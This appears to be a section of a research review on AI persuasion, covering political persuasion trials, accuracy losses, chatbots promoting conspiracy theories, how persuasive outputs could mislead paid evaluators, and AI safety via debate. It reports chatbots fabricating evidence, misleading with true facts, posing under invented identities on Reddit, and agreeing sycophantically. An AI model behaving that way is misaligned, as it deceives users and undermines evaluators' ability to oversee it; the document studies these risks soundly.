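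Information about the user made every model more sycophantic. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the models were responding to details about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that chatbots with memory may need to leave the profile out when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement.

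## Chatbots trained to change political opinions

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but not whether it changed their mind. Kobi Hackenburg and other researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford measured persuasion directly. They had chatbots argue for political positions, recorded how far people's opinions moved, and checked the chatbots' factual claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports their first large set of trials, in which they also optimized some of the chatbots to move opinions as far as possible.

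### Four ways to make a chatbot more persuasive

Participants in the UK rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for that position, and rated their agreement again. The trials covered 707 issues in areas such as healthcare, immigration and taxation, and produced 76,977 responses from more than 42,000 people (Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

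Hackenburg and colleagues compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and found an average difference of 9.4 points. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

The researchers varied four things:

- **Scale.** They gave open models of different sizes the same basic training in conversation. Ten times as much computing power in a model's original training added 1.8 points of persuasion.
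- **Further training.** One method trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The other used a reward model that predicted, from 56,283 conversations, how far a reply would move the listener's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.
- **Prompting.** Each chatbot received one of eight instructions. The most effective told it to present facts and evidence, and was 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction.
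- **Personalization.** Some chatbots received information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it. This added only 0.4 points.

Using the reward model closely resembles the training described in the argument about approval, except that the reward model predicted changes of opinion instead of ratings. It raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. The selection was mild, since keeping the best of 12 drafts shifts a model's output distribution by only about 1.6 nats per reply. Commercial models gained just 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for selection to make much difference.

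### What happened to accuracy

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the chatbots' messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers scored a sample of 198 messages, and their average ratings correlated at 0.84 with the model's. One version of GPT-4o wrote all 198 messages, so the check is weaker evidence that the method works equally well on messages from other models.

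By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate. The table shows how persuasion and accuracy changed with each method for which Hackenburg and colleagues report both.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
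| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The instruction to present facts also made the most persuasive models less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 78% of the time with other instructions and 62% of the time with this one. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed only in OpenAI's later training. The newer one came out a month before the update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. But OpenAI changed many things between versions, so the trials can't show whether training on users' approval made the model more persuasive or less accurate.

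Increasing model size did not produce this trade-off. Among the open models with identical conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, perhaps because a more capable model has more true things to say. Accuracy fell when somebody pushed a model of a given size to persuade harder, or when its developer changed the later training.

### Whether the false claims did the persuading

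Two further tests count against one possible explanation of these results, that false claims persuade people better than true ones. In the first, the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasive effect did not increase. This test is weak because the instruction changed accuracy so little. The second test compared all the experimental conditions and found that, for a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

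The number of claims was a much better predictor of persuasion. When told to present facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated, on average, with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

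AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model under pressure to supply more facts runs out of reliable ones and starts using weaker material. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction fit this account. They moved opinions by 15.9 points and made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average chatbot made 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore made roughly three times as many accurate claims as the average chatbot and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

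This matters for the premise that convincing falsehoods are easier to reach than convincing truths. Accuracy can fall even if false claims are no more convincing than true ones. If true and false claims persuade about equally well, a model that has used up its reliable facts can keep raising its score by inventing claims, and a reward for changing opinions does nothing to discourage this.

Instructions to be truthful don't fully solve the problem either. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues told chatbots to be respectful and factual while supporting candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that conversations moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to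 100, more than the average political advertisement does.

Most of the claims in that study were accurate, but chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge. Each chatbot had to defend its assigned candidate, so some may have lacked reliable material. An AI system free to choose its own answer would not always face that constraint.

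### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Unlike the 2025 trials, the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) included human persuaders. They covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, the partner argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, typically for about 14 minutes.

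The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The researchers let the experts choose their issues and research them in advance, and offered £1,000 cash bonuses. AI moved opinions by about 14 points in the first two experiments, 6 points more than the debaters, and no individual human did better.

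In the second experiment, the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool for practicing against the AI that had beaten them, reviewing their results, and seeing what the AI would have written at important moments. The researchers also created a slower AI by limiting its messages to about the debaters' average length and making it wait about as long as they did before replying.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Effect compared with unrestricted AI (points) |
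|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| AI with human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

Coached debaters tied with the slower AI, whose messages were too short to hold as much information. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. People rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, but their sense that it understood them fell by only about half as much. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, unrestricted AI and people no longer clearly differed in persuasiveness.

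The result doesn't prove that claims alone explain the advantage, because the restrictions also changed length and speed. The chat system also slowed the human persuaders by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of ready-made answers could probably fit more information into a conversation.

It is also unclear why making more claims persuades people. Each claim might add a real reason, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also mistake the number of arguments for the strength of the case, an error that training could exploit. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations.

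Professional canvassers had no more success than the debaters. The third experiment tested 19 canvassers from a UK firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They moved opinions by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI did. The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers increased the average gift by under 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

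Claude had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. This choice drew on an earlier study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which used chatbots to persuade people to sign real petitions and give money. The study indicated that conversations packed with information are good at changing opinions but less effective at getting people to act politically. The number of claims a chatbot makes is therefore a good guide to persuasion on policy questions, but not necessarily to persuasion in general.

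### Why the effects shrink outside experiments

If AI can persuade better than experts, its influence should be visible in politics. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for that influence in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found little. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of those targeted replied. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 10 points, the average across all targeted voters would have moved by less than 0.2 points.

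Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and the trials tested conversations, not advertisements. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT also reached few real people, and some had it write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

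*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, supports the same conclusion. It reports that eight weeks of covert persuasion by AI hardly changed people's political views, whereas single conversations in the laboratory trials moved opinions by several points. This may be because people seldom discuss politics with a chatbot at length unless researchers ask them to.

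Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people and puts AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This is a useful saving for a campaign, but a much smaller advantage than one might expect from the laboratory results alone.

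People sometimes start political conversations with chatbots themselves. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans use them for election information, and that the chatbots get voting facts wrong and recommend candidates. A person who asks for advice has already given the chatbot their attention, but the chatbot usually has not been instructed to persuade them, so its errors may mislead voters without consistently favoring any side.

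These persuasive effects also shrank over time. A month after the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the opinion experiments again after five to ten months. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

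The trials also presented only one side of an issue, whereas voters in an election hear conflicting messages. In the Nature study, conversations about presidential candidates moved opinions by 2 or 3 points, but those about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs moved them by 10 or more. Perhaps voters had heard fewer arguments about psychedelics and had less settled opinions.

An opponent can attack the chatbot as well as its arguments. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and persuaded them less when they perceived it as politically biased. Suspicion does not remove the effect altogether. The AI in the Nature study still persuaded some participants even though, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports, they knew it would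 try.

The absence of visible effects doesn't prove that AI is a poor persuader. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of a typical person and a typical professional. Linch gives more weight to the lack of real-world impact than to experiments in which people gave away fractions of a pound.

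But Linch also describes evidence that experiments may understate how persuasive AI can be. Contractors for OpenAI rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human writers on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Researchers from Zurich later ran the model covertly on the forum, where it reached the 98th percentile. Its posts used invented identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counselor. The two studies measured persuasiveness differently, so the gap is only suggestive, but ordinary experiments seldom permit such lies.

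### How a paid evaluator's position differs

The main barriers to political persuasion largely disappear when people evaluate AI outputs for a living. Their job is to read the outputs, so they can't ignore them as voters ignore text messages. How long the persuasion lasts hardly matters, since the developer records the verdict immediately and may train on it even if the evaluator later has doubts. And in ordinary rating work, nobody is assigned to argue against the output. In these respects, the trial participants, who were paid and heard one side, are a better guide to evaluators than voters are.

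Participants were poor at noticing false claims, which is the most worrying result for evaluation. In the 2026 trials, the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' impression that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. Training a model on either impression would therefore do little to reward accuracy.

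Evaluators may also be less critical because they know an AI wrote the text. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked with a language model, but some participants believed they were talking with a person. Those who believed their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people saw no point in arguing with something whose position they considered fixed. The effect on evaluators could be smaller, because the studies covered matters of taste, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening, and evaluators usually judge a text instead of debating its author.

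Participants in the political trials, however, reported opinions on questions that often had no correct answer, and nobody paid them to find errors. Someone who moves 10 points towards a policy after hearing a mix of true and false claims has not necessarily accepted a wrong answer to a factual question. Evaluators with a search engine and a bonus for finding mistakes should catch many falsehoods that the participants missed.

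Persuasive outputs can take longer to check. At one minute per claim, checking a conversation with 37 claims would take 37 minutes, while Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes for each answer to a reading question. Developers could limit the length of answers, but the slower AI still had about 70% of the unrestricted AI's effect on opinions. A strict limit would also remove true and useful information. Automatic fact-checking of the kind used in these trials could make it easier to penalize false claims during training, although a model could learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

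## Whether truth wins in open competition

Participants in the political trials heard only one side of each issue. Defenders of free speech have long argued that persuasion does less harm when anyone may answer it, because people who hear both sides tend to settle on the truth. If they are right, developers could protect an evaluator by having someone argue the other side.

### Mill and Holmes on open discussion

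In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill opposed silencing any opinion, even one that seems plainly false. He argued that nobody is infallible, and that people who suppress an opinion stop everyone else from finding out whether it was right.

Mill called the claim that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. He thought people were often as zealous for error as for truth, and that truth's real advantage is that people can rediscover it. A government may stamp out a true opinion several times, but over the centuries somebody will usually arrive at it again, and eventually it survives. Mill was writing about persecution, not about the odds in a single open discussion. Still, an evaluator who has three minutes would get little help from an advantage that takes centuries to appear.

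The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes went further in 1919, writing that the best test of truth is an idea's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". He was dissenting from a Supreme Court decision that upheld the convictions of anarchists who had circulated leaflets against American involvement in the First World War. The National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States* excerpts the dissent. Taken literally, Holmes's test makes acceptance the measure of truth, as training on approval does. But he was explaining why governments should not punish speech, and he called the theory an experiment.

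### When rivals reveal the truth

Economists have worked out when competition between persuaders informs the listener. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision. They can withhold information but can't lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they disclose.

Suppose a drug helps 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of patients, with each figure equally likely. The manufacturer has a trial report that proves the true figure and can either publish it or keep quiet. The manufacturer wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible.

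Suppose a drug helps 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of patients, each equally likely, and a skeptical buyer can learn the figure only from the manufacturer. A manufacturer with an 80% drug would publish, so if the manufacturer is silent, the buyer is left with 20%, 40% or 60%, which average 40%. A manufacturer with a 60% drug would therefore do better to publish. That leaves 20% or 40%, which average 30%, so a manufacturer with a 40% drug publishes too, and the buyer can conclude that a silent manufacturer's drug helps 20% of patients.

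A trusting buyer who sees no report assumes the overall average of 50%. The manufacturer exploits this by publishing only when the figure is 60% or 80%. If a competitor has the same report and wants the buyer's estimate to be as low as possible, it will publish whenever the figure is 20% or 40%. The buyer then always sees the report and never has to think about anyone's motives.

Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for background knowledge and strategic skill. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarize this condition as requiring that, whatever the truth is, somebody wants the listener to know it.

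The example fails if the competitor sells a drug with the same active ingredient. Both companies then want a high estimate and keep quiet about bad results, so the trusting buyer believes that a drug that helps 20% of patients helps 50%. It also fails if there is no report to check. The manufacturer can always claim 80% and the competitor 20%, and the buyer learns nothing from either.

### When competition hides information

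Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which companies competing for the same customers prefer to reveal nothing. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any customer. Each company can reveal which customers its drug works for, or reveal nothing. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. The table gives the share of all customers who buy from each company, with company 1 first.

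| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Both companies would sell more if both revealed everything than if neither revealed anything. But each sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does, so competition leaves customers uninformed. If they had colluded to maximize their joint sales, they would have told customers everything.

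The problem disappears if each company can also publish results about its rival's drug, because each gains by exposing the other. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalize this to a condition on what each party can disclose. Whatever the others disclose, each party must be able to produce alone any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. They prove that competition is then never less informative than collusion, whatever the parties want. When the condition fails, there are always some preferences under which competition can be less informative.

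Their model assumes that information costs nothing to produce and that the parties disclose it simultaneously. When parties speak in turn, each may keep quiet for fear of provoking unwelcome revelations from the others. The model also assumes that nobody can obscure useful information with useless messages. This last assumption fits AI persuaders poorly, because the chatbots in the political trials could make more claims than most listeners would have time to examine.

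### The same chatbots on both sides

People seldom check a chatbot's claims while talking with it, so the models' main condition is not met. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether truth is still more persuasive in that situation. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory.

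The conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence for whichever side it argued. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the participants' theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against the theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth. Each participant heard only one side, so the experiments compared the strength of the two cases but did not put them in direct competition.

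The table shows the average change in belief. Its last column gives the share of the chatbot's supporting claims that the fact-check rated false when the chatbot promoted the theory.

| Model | Promoting the theory | Debunking it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
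| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When the models could lie, truth had no consistent advantage. For Claude, Gemini and Grok together, the average change was about 20 points in each direction. Lying more did not clearly make a model more persuasive, since Claude made the fewest false claims of the three and moved people furthest towards the conspiracy. With its ordinary safeguards, GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without them.

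One participant thought it 49% likely that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence for this, the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

Popular conspiracy theories may be unusually easy to defend, because their supporters have spent years collecting arguments that a language model can reuse. A newly invented falsehood might be less persuasive. The participants were also undecided, so the results could differ for firm believers or skeptics.

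### Better ratings for the false side

In the first experiment, participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the strength of the chatbot's arguments at 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 among those who heard the debunking chatbot. They also said they had learned more information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and found the chatbot more collaborative. The two groups considered their chatbots about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the chatbot promoted the conspiracy and by 0.37 when it debunked it. The second experiment produced similar ratings, although the difference in trust was not statistically significant.

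These ratings are more relevant to training than the belief changes. If they roughly follow bell curves, the conspiracy's advocate would score higher on argument strength in about 59% of random pairings with a debunker. Training on that score would favor the false side even though the two sides were equally persuasive. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants liked the advocate because it affirmed a theory they already found partly credible, while the debunker challenged their judgment. This resembles the preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena's votes.

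According to one sentence in the paper, the debunking chatbots were rated higher across all four experiments combined. That contradicts the paper's abstract and discussion, so the sentence may be a mistake, but the pattern is secure only for the first two experiments.

### Where truth had the advantage

Debunking produced large changes more often than promotion did. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while promotion moved 7% that far. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because the average participant started at 55 and had more room to move down than up. Debunking also produced more large changes in the fourth experiment.

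Corrections worked well too. After the AI had promoted a conspiracy, the researchers told participants that it had probably misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the AI promoted the conspiracy. The participant who had reached 99% confidence ended at 10%. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the debunking case also received a correction, which did not weaken the effect of the debunking.

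This is encouraging for any method that lets somebody reply, but the conditions were favorable. The correction came immediately, and the second chatbot had the whole transcript and the first one's secret instructions, whereas in an ordinary dispute nobody announces which side has been lying.

Requiring the model to make accurate claims cut the effect of promoting conspiracies by about two thirds and left debunking roughly as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the conspiracy as instructed, often because it began by presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the conspiracy, its effect was 64% of what it had been without the accuracy requirement.

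The remaining effect came partly from true statements that created a false impression, a technique called paltering. A chatbot can emphasize suspicious facts and leave out the context that explains them. The most accurate quarter of conversations with standard GPT-4o still raised belief in the conspiracy by 11.5 points.

A fourth commercial model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to mislead people even when it wasn't instructed to be accurate. It promoted the theory in only 21% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to and argued against it in 63%, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Its developer had evidently found a way to make a capable model resist such requests, which three other companies had not.

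Participants were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people who would publish a post supporting the conspiracy by 24 percentage points and increased the share who would publish one against it by 22 points. Promotion by Claude or Grok increased supporting posts by less than 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant, and promotion by Gemini had no detectable effect.

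Costello and colleagues think people may fear that spreading something false will hurt their reputation. Evaluators with something to lose might be similarly cautious, but being cautious wouldn't be enough to know which answer is right. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators for correct verdicts, and the evaluators' errors still rose.

### False news on Twitter

On Twitter, people spread false stories faster and more widely than true ones. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, traced about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017, all of stories that fact-checking organizations had investigated. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false chains reached between 1,000 and 100,000.

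The people who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so their popularity can't explain why false stories spread more. Removing automated accounts did not change the main results. With adjustments for the original account's age, activity and audience, false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. They were also more novel, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust. Fact-checkers may choose unusual stories, but three students who checked a separate sample got nearly identical results.

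Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared true and false chains of the same size and found that the differences in depth, breadth and speed almost disappeared. False stories still reached more people, but they apparently spread in the same way as true ones, except that people were more likely to pass them on at each step.

A modest difference in how readily people pass on true and false stories can produce a large difference in how far the stories spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who shares a true story prompts 0.5 further shares on average, and each person who shares a false one prompts 0.85. The average chain then contains 2 people for the true story and almost 7 for the false one.

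People can retweet a story without believing it, which may help explain why the Twitter results differ from those of Costello and colleagues. Their participants had just spent several minutes discussing whether a theory was true when they wrote posts in their own words. A Twitter user can share a surprising story with one click without considering whether it is accurate.

### Repetition and gullibility

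Repetition can also make a statement seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. The effect was about as strong for false statements as for true ones. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), people saw statements up to 27 times, and more repetitions made the statements seem truer.

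Repeating a conspiracy theory once makes it seem only very slightly more true. In an experiment with 296 people, a single repetition raised average truth ratings from 2.83 to 2.91 on a six-point scale (Bowes and Fazio, 2026, *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*).

The effect of repetition depends more on what people do when they first see a statement. Ye and colleagues put the effect at 0.47 when people had read passively and 0.10 when they had judged the statement's truth from the start. Evaluators checking an answer for accuracy are judging its truth from the start, so repetition should influence them less than it influences casual readers. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. But when people received an indication that a particular statement was false, the effect reversed, and repeated statements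 seemed less true than new ones.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much less gullible than most accounts suggest. Yudkowsky had described human judgment as the product of a contest between persuaders and listeners. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier rejects the idea of such an arms race because it assumes that listeners started out gullible. Chimpanzees usually ignore a person who points to where something is. Mercier thinks our ancestors were similarly suspicious, and that humans could safely become more open only because they got better at evaluating what others told them.

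On this view, people today typically err by rejecting accurate information. People who refuse vaccines, for example, have generally heard the correct account and dismissed it. Mercier also points to experiments with logic and mathematics puzzles, in which people readily abandon wrong answers they were confident in when shown a good argument for the right one.

Research on news headlines supports Mercier. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined experiments with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true headlines as more accurate than false ones by 1.12 standard deviations, and were somewhat better at recognizing false headlines than at accepting true ones. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees with Mercier that people are discerning, but doubts his further claim that deception is therefore rare and usually unsuccessful.

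Costello and colleagues' results contradict Mercier less than they seem to. If people respond to good arguments, they will also respond to fabricated evidence they can't check, because it looks the same to them. The headline studies may also be a poor guide to AI outputs. Pfänder and Altay note that false news tends to be more sensational and more politically slanted than true news, and readers can notice these differences. Training on approval can remove such signs, as it removed the obvious errors from the faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

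### What an overseer could arrange

A developer decides what each AI system knows and what earns it a reward. The developer can therefore set up a competition that comes much closer than public discussion to giving rivals opposed interests and letting the audience check their claims, since nobody designs public discussion to do either.

Opposed interests are the easiest to arrange, because a developer can reward one system when the evaluator accepts an answer and another when the evaluator rejects it. Gentzkow and Kamenica mention a study by the economists Dewatripont and Tirole that gives a further reason to do this. When an employer can't see how hard people are searching for information, two advocates with opposed interests can serve the employer better than one neutral investigator. The arrangement protects a trusting evaluator only if the opponent can find and prove what is wrong with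 the answer, so both systems need the same documents and tools. A critic that could discuss only its own answer would be in the same position as the drug companies that kept quiet.

Developers can make many claims checkable by requiring exact quotations, running programs, or giving the evaluator a search engine. These checks would not catch paltering, since every statement in a misleading argument may be true. An opponent could supply the missing context, and the evidence on repetition suggests that pointing to a specific fault would work better than a general warning.

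Making evaluators skeptical is harder. The buyer in the drug example could draw conclusions from silence because they knew that a report existed. An evaluator who doesn't know what evidence an honest answer would include can't tell that something is missing. Choosing experienced evaluators may help a little, since frequent users of AI changed their beliefs less in Costello and colleagues' experiments. But they resisted debunking as well as promotion, so they weren't necessarily better judges.

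An accuracy rule also needs someone to decide what is accurate. *Truthful AI* (2021), which proposes truthfulness standards for AI systems, warns that every mechanism for deciding this will make errors, and that a fixed authority could become a tool of propaganda or stop people from correcting its mistakes. Mill made the same objection to suppressing opinions. The proposed standards would prohibit only egregious falsehoods and leave AI systems free to suggest unconventional views. They would have ruled out much of the invented evidence in the conspiracy experiments, but not the true statements used to mislead.

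In the economic models, the evaluator has unlimited time and understanding, which no arrangement of rewards can provide. A length limit would stop either side from burying the other's best point under dozens of claims, but it wouldn't help an evaluator who can't follow the argument however long or short it is.

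## AI debate and arguments whose flaws nobody can find

In AI debate, two AI systems try to expose each other's errors, and a judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed rules meant to make telling the truth the most persuasive strategy. When a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in 2019 and 2020, it found that a debater can defend a false answer with an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Researchers have only partly solved this problem.

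### The rules of the game

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so they gain nothing by cooperating.

Training rewards the debaters for winning. Two copies of one model can play both sides, which keeps them evenly matched. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate, because the debate is only needed to produce the reward. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues expect that a reward model, which predicts the judge's verdicts, will decide most training debates.

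In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or the weather in Alaska, because each debater attacks the point that matters most. The researchers compare debate to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on a vast number of possible continuations, but one game between two strong players is good evidence about it, and even a novice can count the final score.

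The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If they are right, a lying debater will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, so training debaters to be persuasive will also train them to be truthful. The claim challenges the least settled premise of the argument about approval, that convincing falsehoods are sometimes easier to reach than convincing truths. A false answer may sound better at first, but it wins only if it still sounds better after an equally capable opponent has attacked it. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

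They admit that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. But if the developer rewarded both debaters for honesty instead, the debaters could collect that reward by agreeing on a lie, because the developer has no separate measure of honesty.

### Counting primes

One of their examples shows how a weak judge could settle a question far beyond the judge's own ability. Suppose the question is how many primes are in some range. The judge can add, and can check whether a single number is prime, but can't check the whole range. Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16. Bob knows there are only six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. In each round, Alice must say how many primes are in each half of the disputed range, and Bob picks the half where she is wrong.

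| Disputed range | Alice's count for each half | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice's counts had to add up in every round, so she always had to put her extra prime in one half or the other. If she had told the truth from the start, Bob could not have found a false count to dispute. A range of a billion numbers would take only 30 rounds.

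Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. If a single AI presents an answer with supporting evidence, a judge with limited time can handle problems whose solutions are quick to check, like a completed sudoku (the class NP). With debate, the same judge can handle PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger. It contains every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. The proof relies on restating any such problem as a question about who wins a certain game. The debaters play the game, and the judge only checks the final position.

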